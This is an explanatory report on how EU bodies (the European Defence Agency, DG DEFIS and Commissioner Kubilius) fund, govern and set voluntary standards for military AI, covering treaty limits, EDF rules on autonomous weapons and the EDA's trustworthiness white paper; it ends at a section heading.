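# Who leads the European Union's work on defence AI: the European Defence Agency, DG DEFIS and Commissioner Kubilius

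## What EU bodies can and cannot decide about military AI

The European Union (EU) has 27 member states and no army of its own. The member states command their own armed forces, buy the weapons and write the rules on when soldiers may use force. These powers also cover military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). If a Polish brigade starts using software that picks out vehicles in drone footage, a Polish ministry made that decision and the Polish government answers for it. EU bodies have an earlier and less direct influence. They pay for some of the research, help ministries agree on what to develop together, and make the laws for the civilian market from which much of the technology comes.

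The EU's two most important organisations for military AI are the European Defence Agency (EDA) and the Directorate-General for Defence Industry and Space (DG DEFIS), a department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The EDA, which the member states set up in 2004, helps them plan, research and buy military equipment together. DG DEFIS manages EU money for the defence industry, including the European Defence Fund (EDF), which pays companies and institutes from several countries for defence research and development. DG DEFIS reports to Andrius Kubilius, a former prime minister of Lithuania and the first Commissioner for Defence and Space.

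### What the treaties leave to the states

Under Article 4(2) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". But in Article 2(4) of the EU's other main treaty, the *Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU)*, as reproduced by the University of Oslo, the states gave the Union competence for a common foreign and security policy, including "the progressive framing of a common defence ...". They kept close control of that policy through the Treaty on European Union, under which military decisions need unanimity, the Union cannot pass legislation as part of its foreign and security policy, and its military missions rely on troops and equipment that the states lend.

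Article 41(2) of the Treaty on European Union allows the EU budget to cover most costs of the common foreign and security policy, but not those of "operations having military or defence implications". Member states pay for those operations themselves, normally in proportion to national product. The article gives no reason for this exclusion, but its second paragraph suggests one. A government that abstains from a military decision and makes a formal declaration to that effect does not have to help pay for the operation. If the money came from the common budget, it would be hard to exempt that government, and a neutral state such as Ireland or Austria would end up financing missions it had stayed out of.

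A Commission department can spend EU money on military technology because Article 41(2) governs spending under one chapter of one treaty, and the EDF is not based on that chapter. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021) cites four articles of the TFEU as the fund's legal basis, one on industry and three on research. The preamble, which appears in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476*, gives the fund's aim as a more competitive, innovative and efficient defence industry. The lawmakers set the fund's limits to fit that aim. Under their rules, a development project may not include "the production or use of weapons", and the Union never owns the resulting product.

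Justinas Lingevicius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, argues that the EU emphasises the civilian, commercial side of AI and sidelines the military side, even as its military role grows. Lingevicius writes in *Tracing Military AI in the EU* that military power therefore spreads across industrial, research and digital policy, where it is harder to hold anyone to account. The criticism concerns candour more than legality, and on that point it is hard to dismiss, because a fund for new defence products is military policy in any ordinary sense of the words.

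EU industrial policy also has a legal limit, because the Union may only support what member states do in this field. Under Article 2(5) of the TFEU (University of Oslo text), binding EU acts in such fields may not harmonise national laws. The Commission can therefore attach conditions to a grant, but it cannot use the same legal basis to tell an army which AI it may field.

### Two chains of authority

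The EDA works under the authority of the Council of the EU, where ministers from the national governments meet. Its political head is the High Representative for Foreign Affairs and Security Policy, a post Kaja Kallas has held since December 2024. A Steering Board of defence ministers or their representatives makes the agency's decisions, and a chief executive, currently André Denk, runs it from day to day. DG DEFIS is part of the Commission and has no separate legal status. Its director-general reports to Kubilius, who needs the agreement of his fellow Commissioners for anything large because the Commission decides as a group.

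| | EDA | DG DEFIS |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Agency with its own legal personality | Department of the Commission |
| Political head | High Representative Kaja Kallas | Commissioner Andrius Kubilius |
| Who appoints the political head | The national leaders, with the Commission president's agreement; Parliament must consent to the Commission as a whole | The national leaders, from a list that the Council and the Commission president agree; Parliament must consent to the Commission as a whole |
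| Who appoints the top official | The Steering Board, for three years, with a possible two more | The Commission |
| Who pays | The member states, in proportion to national income | The EU budget |
| Who can say no | Any single state, on most matters | Parliament or the Council, on laws and budgets; a committee of member states, on spending plans and grants |

The agency's statute, the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2015/1835* (2015), gives each government an unusually strong power to block decisions. The Steering Board normally decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 55 per cent of the states, representing at least 65 per cent of the population. But if one state declares that it will oppose a decision "for important and stated reasons of national policy", the board does not vote. The matter can then go to the Council, which must decide unanimously. The agency's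 yearly budget always requires unanimity. The Commission has a seat on the board but no vote.

The EDA can run a project without every member state. A few governments can start one among themselves, pay for it separately and let others join later. Most of what the agency can achieve therefore depends on finding a willing group. Denk wrote in *The future of EU defence* (2026) that the agency "belongs to the Member States", which accurately describes its statute.

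No single government can block DG DEFIS in this way, but a group of them can block a grant. Before the Commission adopts the EDF's yearly work programme or awards its grants, it must submit the draft to a committee of member-state representatives, who vote by qualified majority. If the committee rejects the draft, or there is no qualified majority for or against it, the Commission may not adopt it and must either amend it or go to an appeal committee. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU also gave the EDA a place on this committee as an observer.

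Governments and Parliament also control EU spending. Both must approve the annual budget, according to *Budgetary procedure 2027* (2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, EPRS. Parliament passed the 2027 budget by 406 votes to 184, The Brussels Times reported in *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus* (2026). New spending programmes also need a law. When the Commission wanted €115 million for small firms with disruptive defence products, it had to wait for ministers' final approval, which the Council of the EU announced in October in *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation* (2026).

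The Commission has far more money for defence than the EDA. Defence ministers gave the EDA €78 million for 2027, 8.7 per cent more than the year before, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *EU agrees on eight areas for defence cooperation* (2026). The EU budget for the same year includes about €3.1 billion for security and defence, according to Fox and Lion's *EU agrees 2027 budget with €3.1 billion for defence* (2026). That is about forty times as much, though it is the smallest of the budget's seven headings. The comparison slightly overstates the Commission's advantage, because the heading covers more than research and the EDA's figure leaves out projects that groups of states pay for separately. Still, companies looking for a grant have an obvious reason to watch DG DEFIS first.

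As High Representative, Kallas heads the European Defence Agency and is also a vice-president of the Commission. The post carries more visibility than power over the agency. Kallas convenes and chairs its Steering Board, but only the member states vote there. In the January *Keynote speech at the European Defence Agency Annual Conference 2026*, Kallas asked the agency "to lead, not just facilitate" and to become the EU's hub for defence innovation, including AI. Kallas also reminded ministers that the agency's resources and mandate come from them, and complained that one country's veto should not set policy for all the others. These changes depend on national governments, which Kallas cannot instruct.

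Kubilius's brief is wider on the economic side. The European Commission's *Andrius Kubilius* page lists a single market for defence products and a stronger EDF among his tasks, along with close work with the High Representative. Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen of Finland, whose portfolio includes digital technology, is responsible for civilian AI policy, and neither Kubilius nor Kallas is in charge of AI as such. Virkkunen's responsibilities include the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, which sets stricter duties for riskier systems and does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Much AI is dual-use, with both civilian and military uses, so a company that sells one product to both kinds of customer may have to deal with Kubilius, Kallas and Virkkunen.

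### One project, from need to purchase

A tool could use AI to spot small drones around an air base from pictures, radar signals and sound. It would only raise an alarm, and a person would decide what to do about the drone.

The project starts with a need that several armed forces share. At this stage, the EDA's staff do the groundwork and the Steering Board decides. On 17 November 2026, for example, the ministers on the board endorsed eight areas for joint work, including layered protection against drones for military units and critical infrastructure, Nordic Defence Sector reported. Such an endorsement doesn't oblige anyone to buy anything, but it shows the Commission and industry where demand is likely to be.

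Next, the need has to become a funded research topic. DG DEFIS drafts the EDF's work programme, the committee of member states votes on it, and the Commission adopts it. DG DEFIS cannot choose topics freely, because the fund's rules require them to fit priorities that the states have agreed among themselves. The November decision would matter a good deal at this stage.

Companies and institutes then compete for the grant, and must normally apply in groups of at least three, from three different countries. Independent experts help assess the proposals and screen them for ethical problems, and the Commission makes the award, again with the committee's approval. A drone alarm should pass the ethics screening easily. The fund may not support lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility of meaningful human control over strikes against people, but the European Parliament and Council of the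 EU expressly allowed funding for early warning systems. For research, the grant can cover all eligible costs.

If the research works and the group wants to build a prototype, it needs the support of national ministries. At least two states must confirm in writing that they intend to buy the product or use the technology, and they must agree on common technical specifications. A detector that no ministry wants will go no further, however good its test results. The fund's basic rate also drops to 20 per cent of a prototype's eligible costs, before bonuses, so governments or the companies themselves have to find much of the rest.

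Each member state decides which military AI to buy. Its defence ministry chooses the product and pays with money approved by its national parliament, and a national authority certifies that the tool meets the applicable rules. A 2009 EU directive on defence procurement affects how the ministry runs the tender, but Article 346 of the TFEU allows a state to depart from the usual procedure where its essential security interests require it. Several ministries may also ask the EDA to organise a joint purchase, which it does only on behalf of those that asked.

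The EU's role ends at delivery. The armed forces decide where to put the sensors, how far to trust the alarm, and whether to respond to a drone with a phone call, a jammer or a missile. If the company sells the same detector to a civilian airport, the detector falls under the AI Act.

### Three positions

No single official or body decides on military AI as a whole, and people who want to change that disagree about how. One camp wants to use EU money to build faster. Kubilius and DG DEFIS are closest to this view, which holds that Europe's armed forces need AI soon, that national markets are too small and divided to supply it, and that common funding can speed up development. A second approach, centred on the EDA, is for states to cooperate under voluntary standards. Ministries would agree on how to test military AI and what to expect of it, and each would remain free to apply the standards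 in its own way.

The third position is that military AI should come under binding EU rules, either through a change to the AI Act or through a separate law. Its supporters doubt that armed forces and their suppliers will restrain themselves when restraint slows them down. Lingevicius writes that the European Parliament wanted a more active approach to bringing the military into AI policy, while the Commission preferred to leave it out. The three positions overlap, since one can want both EU money and EU rules. The EDF already combines the two through its ban on certain autonomous weapons, but that ban is a grant condition and binds only those who take the grant. A general rule for armies would have to overcome Article 4(2) and the governments that rely on it.

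## Kubilius and DG DEFIS: build European military AI faster

Andrius Kubilius trained as a physicist at Vilnius University and came into politics through Sąjūdis, the movement for Lithuania's independence. He was prime minister from 1999 to 2000 and again from 2008 to 2012, and became Commissioner in December 2024, according to the European Commission. The Commission describes his task as ensuring that Europe "spends more, spends better and spends European" on defence. His views on AI are part of a wider argument that Europe builds weapons too slowly for the danger it faces.

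### The case for speed

Kubilius sees Russia as the danger. On 16 March 2026 he told an audience in Brussels that Europe was likely to face Russian aggression and had to be ready for military independence (Dell'Omodarme, 2026). In the summer, he told listeners at Georgetown University that Russia was outproducing Europe in many areas and would be able to launch ten million drones the following year (*Speech by Commissioner Kubilius at “EU Defense Night”*).

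Kubilius also expects less American help. In February he told the European Parliament that replacing US space intelligence and air-to-air refuelling should be a key priority, according to Aaj News' *Europe needs European defence union, EU official says* (2026). At Georgetown he still called Europe and the United States natural allies and invited American companies to invest more in Europe's defence industry.

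Kubilius draws a lesson from Ukraine about who should start innovation. In *Keynote speech by Commissioner Kubilius at NATO-Ukraine Defence Innovators Forum*, he said that the Ukrainian leaders who created the country's "drone army" in 2023 told him they could not have done it had they listened to their generals. Start-ups built the drones first, and the army changed its orders and doctrine only after the drones had proved effective. In Europe, he argued, a few large contractors shape what ministries ask for, and up to 80 per cent of defence procurement is awarded directly, without a public tender, which leaves little room for small firms. The result is what he calls "haute couture" weapons, which are advanced but expensive and hard to make in quantity, while Ukraine makes weapons that are "good enough".

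Kubilius did not mention AI by name in either of those speeches, and his remarks on the subject are brief. At the AI in Defence Summit in Brussels, he conceded that the EU was "behind on investments" compared with the United States and China, but said that Europe was radically increasing its defence spending. Besliu (2026) reports these remarks in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* and places the summit in January, while the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *AI in Defence 2026* dates it to 2 February.

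On 16 March, someone asked Kubilius about Anthropic. The American AI company had wanted assurances from the US Department of Defense that the military would not use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons. The department insisted on being able to use it for "any lawful purpose" and designated the company a supply chain risk, according to *Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute Reverberates in European Capitals* (Ball, 2026). Kubilius replied that the Commission was ready to support all possible developments in AI, "including attracting foreign companies", and would not object if an American firm wanted to become European, according to Forum Europa's *The EU is open to attracting foreign companies*. In Forum Europa's account, he discussed only industrial policy, although the question concerned a supplier's ethical limits.

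Kubilius added that Europe often starts late and then does well. His example was Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, which followed the American GPS and is now, he said, three times more accurate. Galileo is a weak precedent for AI, because leading AI models go out of date in months, while navigation satellites stay useful for years, which gives a latecomer more time to catch up.

### The drone figure in the Transformation Roadmap

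The European Commission set out its programme in the *EU Defence Industry Transformation Roadmap* in November 2025. The roadmap cites evidence in a footnote that AI-enabled navigation raised the probability of drones in Ukraine hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

The figure comes from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report for the Washington think tank CSIS by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. A pilot normally steers a small attack drone by radio until it strikes, and jamming tends to break the link. Autonomous navigation improves results because the drone no longer needs constant manual control or a stable connection, as Bondar explained in a passage that Breaking Defense (2025) quoted. The improvement concerns the last stretch of the flight. None of the AI that Ukraine uses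 covers the whole sequence from identifying a target to striking it, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*.

For these figures, CSIS drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and drone manufacturers, and manufacturers have an obvious interest in reporting a high success rate. The figures are also imprecise. CSIS describes strikes as three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits a rise from 20 per cent to 70 or 80, but a rise from 10 per cent would be seven- or eightfold. They look like rounded estimates from experience, and the gain is presumably smaller where jamming is light and the pilot is good.

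Still, some improvement is easy to believe. CSIS found that one or two drones often did the work of eight or nine, The Decoder reported, and one Ukrainian company sells a navigation module for $50 to $100. An army would want the module at that price even if the true improvement were half as large. But the figure is evidence for only one cheap, narrow tool, so it cannot support the Commission's broader statement that AI is also central to superiority in command, logistics and virtual-reality training.

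### From promises to law

AGILE, the €115 million fund for small firms that ministers approved in October, has moved furthest of the Roadmap's proposals. The Commission first described a pilot whose activities would produce results within 6 to 12 months. The version it presented in March 2026 offers a grant decision within four months and expects delivery to armed forces in one to three years, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission presents programme for agile and rapid defence innovation* (2026). That is slower than the original wording suggested, though still quick for defence. The money should cover 20 to 30 projects at €1 million to €5 million each, as Euronews reported in *Can AGILE boost the EU’s defence readiness?*

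Cuomo (2026) reported that Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on AGILE on 15 July. Under the text that committees backed, set out in the European Parliament's *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation (AGILE)*, the programme is due to run only through calendar year 2027. In December 2026, it therefore had a legal basis but had not yet produced results.

Other parts of the agenda have advanced unevenly:

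- The Commission launched its Tech Alliances, which bring start-ups together with the armed forces that might use their products, within days of publishing the Roadmap, as it announced in the European Commission's *Launch event of the EUDIS Tech Alliance* (2025).
- In December 2025 the EU amended the EDF and four other spending programmes to encourage defence investment, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts interinstitutional agreement on ‘mini-omnibus for defence’* (2025).
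- In June 2026 negotiators agreed on a simplification package to speed up permits and ease defence procurement and transfers between member states, as Euronews reported in *‘Europe cannot afford bureaucratic paralysis’* (2026).

Kubilius told his Georgetown audience that the EU had cut the wait for a permit to build a defence plant from as much as four years to 60 days. A deal between negotiators does not bind permit offices until Parliament and the Council formally approve it, so applicants' waiting times in 2027 will be the practical test. The procurement changes probably matter more to AI firms, since software companies seldom need new factories.

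Building military AI takes computing power. In the Roadmap, the Commission promised to make it easier, from 2026, for defence start-ups to use the EU's AI Factories and planned Gigafactories, which are publicly supported computing centres for training AI models. Training also requires suitable data, and the Commission names limited access to shared defence data as an obstacle. It plans to address this with a common defence data space, which is not due until 2028.

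The Commission also called on member states to spend at least 10 per cent of their arms procurement budgets on emerging and disruptive technologies. It can only encourage them, and it promised advice from the EDA. Ministries could meet much of the target by relabelling, for example by counting the software in tanks and aircraft they already planned to buy.

### How the EDF pays for AI

The EDF is much larger and slower than AGILE. After the Commission adopts the yearly work programme, it publishes calls for proposals and gives consortia some months to apply.

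Besides the experts' scoring and the vote of the member states' committee, a project must pass an ethics check before the Commission signs a grant agreement and work can begin. Applicants first assess their own project. The Commission then screens that self-assessment with help from outside experts, sends projects that raise serious questions to a fuller review, and must reject any it finds unacceptable.

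All this takes time. The Commission began signing agreements for the EDF's 2024 round in December 2025, according to CMS's *AI in Defence in Europe* (2026). In the Roadmap, the Commission praised Ukrainian companies for delivering drones and software within weeks. Some of the delay protects public money, and projects involving companies from several countries need careful contracts. But an AI team that applied in 2024 will have started work with a plan written for an earlier generation of models.

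The EDF's 2024 round gave almost €1 billion to 62 projects with more than 600 participating organisations. In April 2026 the Commission announced €1.07 billion for 57 projects from the 2025 round, CMS reported. The Commission sets aside 4 to 8 per cent of the EDF's annual budget for disruptive technologies, which would be roughly €43 million to €86 million of the latest round. This understates what the fund spends on AI, because many ordinary projects also include AI.

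The current AI projects are mostly specialised tools. CMS lists a swarm of ten drones (Small UAS), software that interprets satellite images (IntSen2), agents that respond to cyberattacks with varying degrees of autonomy (AIDA), and flying and ground robots that carry supplies and gather data on the battlefield (SABER). LODESTAR II gives soldiers an augmented-reality display with an AI processor worn on the body. NEUROQUAD combines AI with neurotechnology and quantum computing to monitor and predict a pilot's mental state in flight.

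An earlier grant gave FaRADAI €18 million to develop AI that adapts to military settings where data are scarce, Besliu writes. For example, an army may have few pictures of an enemy's newest vehicle, and a model trained on those few can fail when the camouflage changes. Another earlier grant gave €13.5 million to EU-GUARDIAN, led by the Spanish company Indra, for a system that automates the handling of cyber incidents across military networks. Outsiders learn little about how such projects are going. When Besliu asked HENSOLDT, one of the companies involved in FaRADAI, about the project, it referred her to the project's coordinator and the responsible EU authority.

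### The rule on autonomous weapons

The EDF's ban on lethal autonomous weapons covers only those "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over selecting and engaging human targets. This wording is looser than CMS's summary, which says that projects involving autonomous weapons must ensure such control. If a weapon has one mode in which a person approves each strike and another in which nobody does, it arguably offers the *possibility* of control and so could qualify for funding.

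The ban covers only strikes against humans, so a drone that hunts unmanned radar stations on its own seems to fall outside it, while a crewed tank is a harder case. The exception for early warning systems also extends to defensive countermeasures, so the EDF could pay for a gun that shoots down incoming drones without waiting for an operator. That exception makes sense, since a person may have only seconds to react and the target is a machine. The ban's central term is the problem. Ball reports little consensus on what counts as meaningful human involvement in a targeting decision, and asks whether an outsourced worker ticking boxes would be enough.

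The rule has survived the recent amendments. CMS described it as current in May 2026, months after the EU changed the EDF's regulation, and according to Euronews's summary, the June package dealt with permits, procurement and transfers. The rule's future after 2027 is less certain, because the regulation is tied to the EU budget that ends that year. In the Roadmap, the Commission expects later support for innovative defence firms to come from a new European Competitiveness Fund. Parliament and the Council would have to write the ban into the new fund's rules, and could tighten or loosen the wording.

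### Buyers, budgets and American models

Research grants do not help an army that never buys the resulting products. In the Roadmap, the Commission acknowledges a "notable disconnect" between defence research, including many EDF projects, and procurement. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Besliu that the EDF is an instrument for research and development only.

The Commission's remedy is to make buying easier. It promised a marketplace by the end of 2026 where ministries could buy directly from companies with EDF backing, and a revision of the EU's procurement directive to help small firms. Neither would oblige a ministry to place an order. The EDF's process is also at odds with Kubilius's own account of Ukraine, in which engineers built what the generals had not asked for. Governments agree on the EDF's priorities first, and engineers apply afterwards. AGILE, with its smaller grants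 to individual companies, is closer to the Ukrainian model. But Ukraine's start-ups also had an army at war next door that could try a new drone the same week, which a fast grant cannot provide.

Critics also say the sums are too small, and Kubilius agrees. He told the Georgetown audience that EU defence funds were about a hundred times smaller than national ones and amounted to "small potatoes". He expects member states to spend €7 trillion on defence over ten years, and the next seven-year EU budget, from 2028, to include around €130 billion for defence and space. If governments accept that proposed budget, the ratio of national to EU funding would fall to nearly forty to one.

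He replies that a little common funding can solve a problem that no single state would tackle. He credits an EU programme with raising Europe's ammunition output from 200,000 rounds a year to two million since 2023, and says output would not have risen without it. That surely overstates the programme's effect, since governments were also ordering far more shells. The example does show that modest subsidies can work when everyone knows what to make and somebody wants to buy it, but military AI often meets neither condition.

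Dependence on American AI is the hardest problem for a policy of buying European. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) argued in November that European allies must be able to use AI in defence without the United States, above all without its advanced models. It wants Europe to build an entire AI ecosystem of its own. The risk of dependence had become clear in June, when the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its most powerful models on national security grounds and the Commission had to work out what this meant for European users, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk' after US AI order* (2026).

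Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen answered that Europe was "not a security risk" and that the order showed the need for technological sovereignty. She urged quick adoption of a package that would favour European companies in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI. This preference may bring European suppliers more customers, but it does not improve their AI models.

How much this matters depends on the kind of AI. Ukraine took publicly available models, retrained them on its own combat data and put them on drones, Breaking Defense reported. The EDF's specialised projects could do the same, and no foreign government can switch off a model once a country holds its own copy. Coordinating operations on land, at sea, in the air and in other domains at once is more demanding, and ICDS thinks it requires advanced models. None of the EDF projects that CMS describes is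 building a general-purpose model of that kind.

Kubilius wants European alternatives but does not reject American suppliers in the meantime. In September he called Palantir, the American company that sells data and AI software to armed forces, "a great company" and described AI for warfare as crucial, Euronews (2026) reported. Officials say Europe has no exact equivalent with Palantir's scale and operational experience, according to The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*. In October Lithuania's State Defence Council decided to keep examining whether the country's army should buy Palantir's systems. Kubilius responded by stressing the importance of a European counterpart, Ambrazaitytė and Perminas reported in *Lietuvai sprendžiant dėl „Palantir“ sistemos, Andrius Kubilius pabrėžia europietiško analogo svarbą*. Kubilius, a former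 Lithuanian prime minister, can advise the government in Vilnius, but the decision is the government's.

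## The European Defence Agency: cooperation among states and voluntary standards

The European Defence Agency offers ministries common testing methods, shared data, field trials and, increasingly, help with joint purchases. Ministries may find these useful when they develop or buy a system, but can ignore all of them. The agency does not try to steer choices such as Lithuania's over Palantir.

### Šedivý and Denk

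Jiří Šedivý, a former Czech defence minister, ran the agency from 2020 to May 2025, and much of its current AI work began under him. The agency's action plan on AI, as summarised in NetLaw's *Europe's Defence Data Space*, covers a shared vocabulary, an EU-wide data space, standards, testing, and requirements for ethics and trustworthiness. In May 2022 ministers approved an innovation hub, now called HEDI, within the agency to strengthen its existing innovation work and start new activities, according to Research Professional News' *New European Defence Agency unit comes amid broader push on defence coordination*. In September 2023 more than 200 people attended an agency workshop on trusted AI, which led to the working group that wrote the TAID white paper. The agency published the paper on 9 May 2025, a week before Šedivý's successor took over.

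That successor, the German lieutenant general André Denk, is the first senior officer in the post. He studied mechanical engineering and spent much of his career in logistics. As deputy chief executive from 2023, he led the agency's joint purchase of artillery shells for Ukraine, according to his profile on the European Defence Agency website. He wants member states to research, test and buy more together. In *Countdown to 2030* (2026), an issue of the agency's magazine *European Defence Matters*, he writes that "spending more is not the same as becoming stronger". Member states invested €134 billion in defence in 2025, but less than a quarter of that went through joint purchases.

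Denk agrees with Kubilius about speed. At a field trial near Rome in July 2025, he said the war in Ukraine had compressed years of development into weeks (European Defence Agency, 2025). The two differ over who should lead. Kubilius wants to use EU money and law to change what ministries buy, whereas Denk writes that the agency "can never replace national decision-making". In his view, the agency prepares projects with member states, and the Commission can then take them up. In May 2026 he said this work with member states had led to eight proposals for European Defence Projects of Common Interest, which were now with the Commission (Gessant, 2026, *European Defence Agency aims to have complete picture of its strengthening*).

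He sees no competition with NATO either, because stronger European forces strengthen the alliance. That argument is easy to make about artillery shells, but it could become harder to make about AI if the agency and NATO recommended different tests for the same software. The 23 of the EU's 27 members that also belong to NATO would then have two sets of recommendations to consider.

### Building risk into the purchase

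The agency's main attempt at a common standard for AI is its 2025 white paper, *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*. Ten of the paper's 16 named authors work for companies, including Airbus, Thales, MBDA and Indra, which sell weapons and military electronics. Three come from defence ministries (two from Italy's and one from Romania's), two from universities and one from the agency. The group submitted the text to the EU's defence ministries on 9 December 2024, and according to the version history, the ministries reviewed and approved it. The group's stated aim is only to offer "food for thought", which ministries may use as a reference point for later research.

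Under the most practical proposal, a ministry buying a system would first write the properties it wants into the technical specification. The project team would then assess the risks before the critical design review, the formal check of a detailed design before anyone builds it. For each risk, the designers would add a countermeasure and the team would choose how to measure whether it works.

One risk with the drone alarm described earlier might be that it misses drones in fog. The designers could give more weight to sound, and the team could measure the share of drones it detects in fog at one kilometre. Testers would check that share in the acceptance trials, and the armed forces would decide whether they could tolerate the remaining misses. The working group lists 45 properties for this purpose, from accuracy and robustness to controllability, which includes meaningful human control.

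The timing is the best part of the proposal, because designers can remove a flaw fairly cheaply while the system exists only on paper. If testers find the same flaw in a finished product that the ministry has already paid for, everyone involved has a reason to call it acceptable. But the group lets those who buy and use the system decide how much risk is acceptable, so two ministries could follow the process faithfully and field alarms of very different quality.

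### The W-shaped cycle

Engineers often draw the development of a complex system as a V. They work down one side from requirements to detailed design, and up the other from tests of single parts to a test of the whole. For AI, the TAID working group adopts a W from civil aviation, which amounts to two rounds of design and testing:

1. On the computers used for training, developers specify what the AI must do and under which conditions, collect the data, train the model and test it.
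2. On the hardware that will carry the AI, such as a drone's onboard processor, they install the model and test it again, first by itself and then as part of the complete system.

A trained model is often too large for a small processor, so engineers cut out parts of it and store its numbers less precisely. The second round of tests matters because the reduced model may give different answers from the one that passed the first. In both rounds, engineers test the model together with the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs, since a fault in either can spoil the result.

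All this testing assumes that developers can describe the system's working conditions in advance. They largely can for an airliner, because regulations define flight paths and procedures, the weather stays within known limits, and the authorities announce changes well ahead. It is harder for a system used in war, because the enemy deliberately changes the conditions.

The working group gives the example of a fighter aircraft whose AI has learned to tell anti-aircraft batteries from the vegetation around them. The enemy covers the batteries with branches overnight, and the AI no longer detects them. The air force has to retrain it before the next mission, which leaves no time to repeat the whole W.

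The group therefore wants "incremental qualification", a quicker procedure for approving updates, but acknowledges that the methods for it still have to be invented. It describes the problem as trading off the safety of the system and its users against the mission and war aims. The group discusses humanitarian law elsewhere, but this trade-off omits people on the ground, who have the most to lose if a hasty update makes the system mistake a farm building for a battery.

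### From checks beforehand to checks in operation

If developers can test less in advance, the system needs more supervision while it runs. The working group expects such a shift from development assurance to runtime assurance. Separate software would monitor the AI and compare its behaviour with what the designers specified. If the software detected a problem, it could alert the operator, switch to a backup or turn off some functions.

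Such a monitor could detect a failing sensor or an image unlike anything in the training data. It would have more trouble with the camouflaged battery, which looks like an ordinary clump of trees. The group also lists important parts of runtime assurance as research topics, including supervising drone swarms and handing decisions from a person to a machine, so a ministry can't simply buy them ready-made.

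The group is inconsistent about deception. It treats camouflage as a central military problem in its chapter on testing, but later calls painting tanks pink to fool an AI "a very remote concern", because autonomous vehicles could not yet do basic things such as travel cross-country without satellite navigation. But in October 2026 the agency announced that one of its projects had shown unmanned aircraft navigating without satellite signals, according to the headlines on the European Defence Agency's *Latest news* (2026) page. As more of these basic functions work, an enemy has more reason to try to fool autonomous systems.

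### The armed drone

The European Defence Agency's annex to the white paper describes nine use cases, from aerial refuelling to automated cyber defence. In the eighth, an operator sends out a drone carrying an autonomous weapon to disable a target. The working group sees clear advantages because no soldier has to approach the target, one person may be able to handle several drones, and the armed forces can reach places that were previously too dangerous. It classes the preservation of human life as an opportunity, and accountability, explainability, predictability and controllability as risks.

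In the case, the group makes a surprising argument for more autonomy. It suggests that in a fully autonomous mode, the operator could instruct the weapon never to fire on people within a certain area, so that it destroys only infrastructure. The EDF's rule on autonomous weapons would probably not exclude such a drone, because the rule covers only strikes against people. But the safeguard depends on how well the drone recognises people, and the drone might detect a guard outside a fuel depot but miss the repair crew inside.

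The use case is weakest on what happens when the radio link is lost. The group wants the operator and the commanders to know when a person is in control and when the machine is. If the link fails, they should also know what the drone is likely to do next. The possibilities include abandoning the mission, hovering until contact returns, continuing towards the target and choosing a new one. The group leaves the choice among these to the rules of engagement and to national and EU doctrine. But if the drone chooses a new target while out of contact, the operator and commanders haven't decided whom or what it strikes, even if they predicted that it would choose one. A standard for meaningful human control would have to exclude that option, or at least specify when it is acceptable.

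### Three recommendations that could change practice

The white paper's recommendation on general-purpose AI has probably gained the most importance of its 14 recommendations since 2025. The working group wants a common evaluation for large models that help with mission planning, threat analysis and other decisions. It would cover accuracy, transparency, robustness and compliance with the law, and could borrow from the AI Act's requirements for high-risk civilian systems. A language model that invents an enemy position can ruin a plan even if it controls no weapon. Ministries could also use the evaluation to compare American and European products.

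The group also recommends listing which of the more than 300 military test centres in the agency's existing network can test AI. The list would cost little and would mainly help small states, which cannot build every kind of test site themselves.

The third concerns dependence on foreign technology. The group proposes a shared way to measure it and a database of "sovereign AI technologies", which the agency would maintain. It does not want to ban foreign products, so a ministry might accept a non-European component if, for example, an independent monitor could detect unintended behaviour. This approach is more flexible than a strict rule to buy European and deals sensibly with hidden faults, but it does not address the risk that a supplier withdraws its service, which the American order against Anthropic's models exposed in June.

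### Sharing data without giving it away

Military data are scarce, often secret and quickly out of date. In January 2026 the European Defence Agency presented a Defence AI Data Space Blueprint, which sets out how ministries could share data securely, keep control of them and set the conditions for access and use. It also shows how existing EU rules on data sharing could apply to defence, according to the agency's announcement (*Webinar*, 2026).

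According to NetLaw, the design is federated and respects national sovereignty. In a federated system, each owner keeps its own data instead of putting it all in one central store, and decides who may use it and for what. For instance, a navy could let a foreign research institute use its sonar recordings to train a model for one project but refuse them to a company.

Another use case from the annex describes data-centric security, a technique that would suit such a system. The owner encrypts each item and attaches a label that determines who may open it, so the data stay protected when they move to another network. Somebody first has to label the huge quantities of existing files. The working group wants AI to propose the labels and people to decide the doubtful cases.

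In early February 2026 the agency and the Commission agreed on the direction for the common defence data space due in 2028, according to Defense Magazine's *Brussels Bets on Digital Sovereignty* (2026). That report gives 2030 as the date for full operation. Digital Watch's *EU plans a secure military data space by 2030* gives the same year and adds that the system should not rely on American technology. The dates are compatible if the data space opens in 2028 and is complete in 2030, but an AI developer shouldn't count on much from it before then. In the meantime, the white paper suggests synthetic data and models that need fewer examples.

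National control makes the plan acceptable to ministries but also limits what it can achieve. The most valuable recordings, such as the radar signature of a new Russian missile, tend to be the most secret. A state gains little from sharing its recordings unless others share theirs, which they are not obliged to do.

### Robots on a training ground

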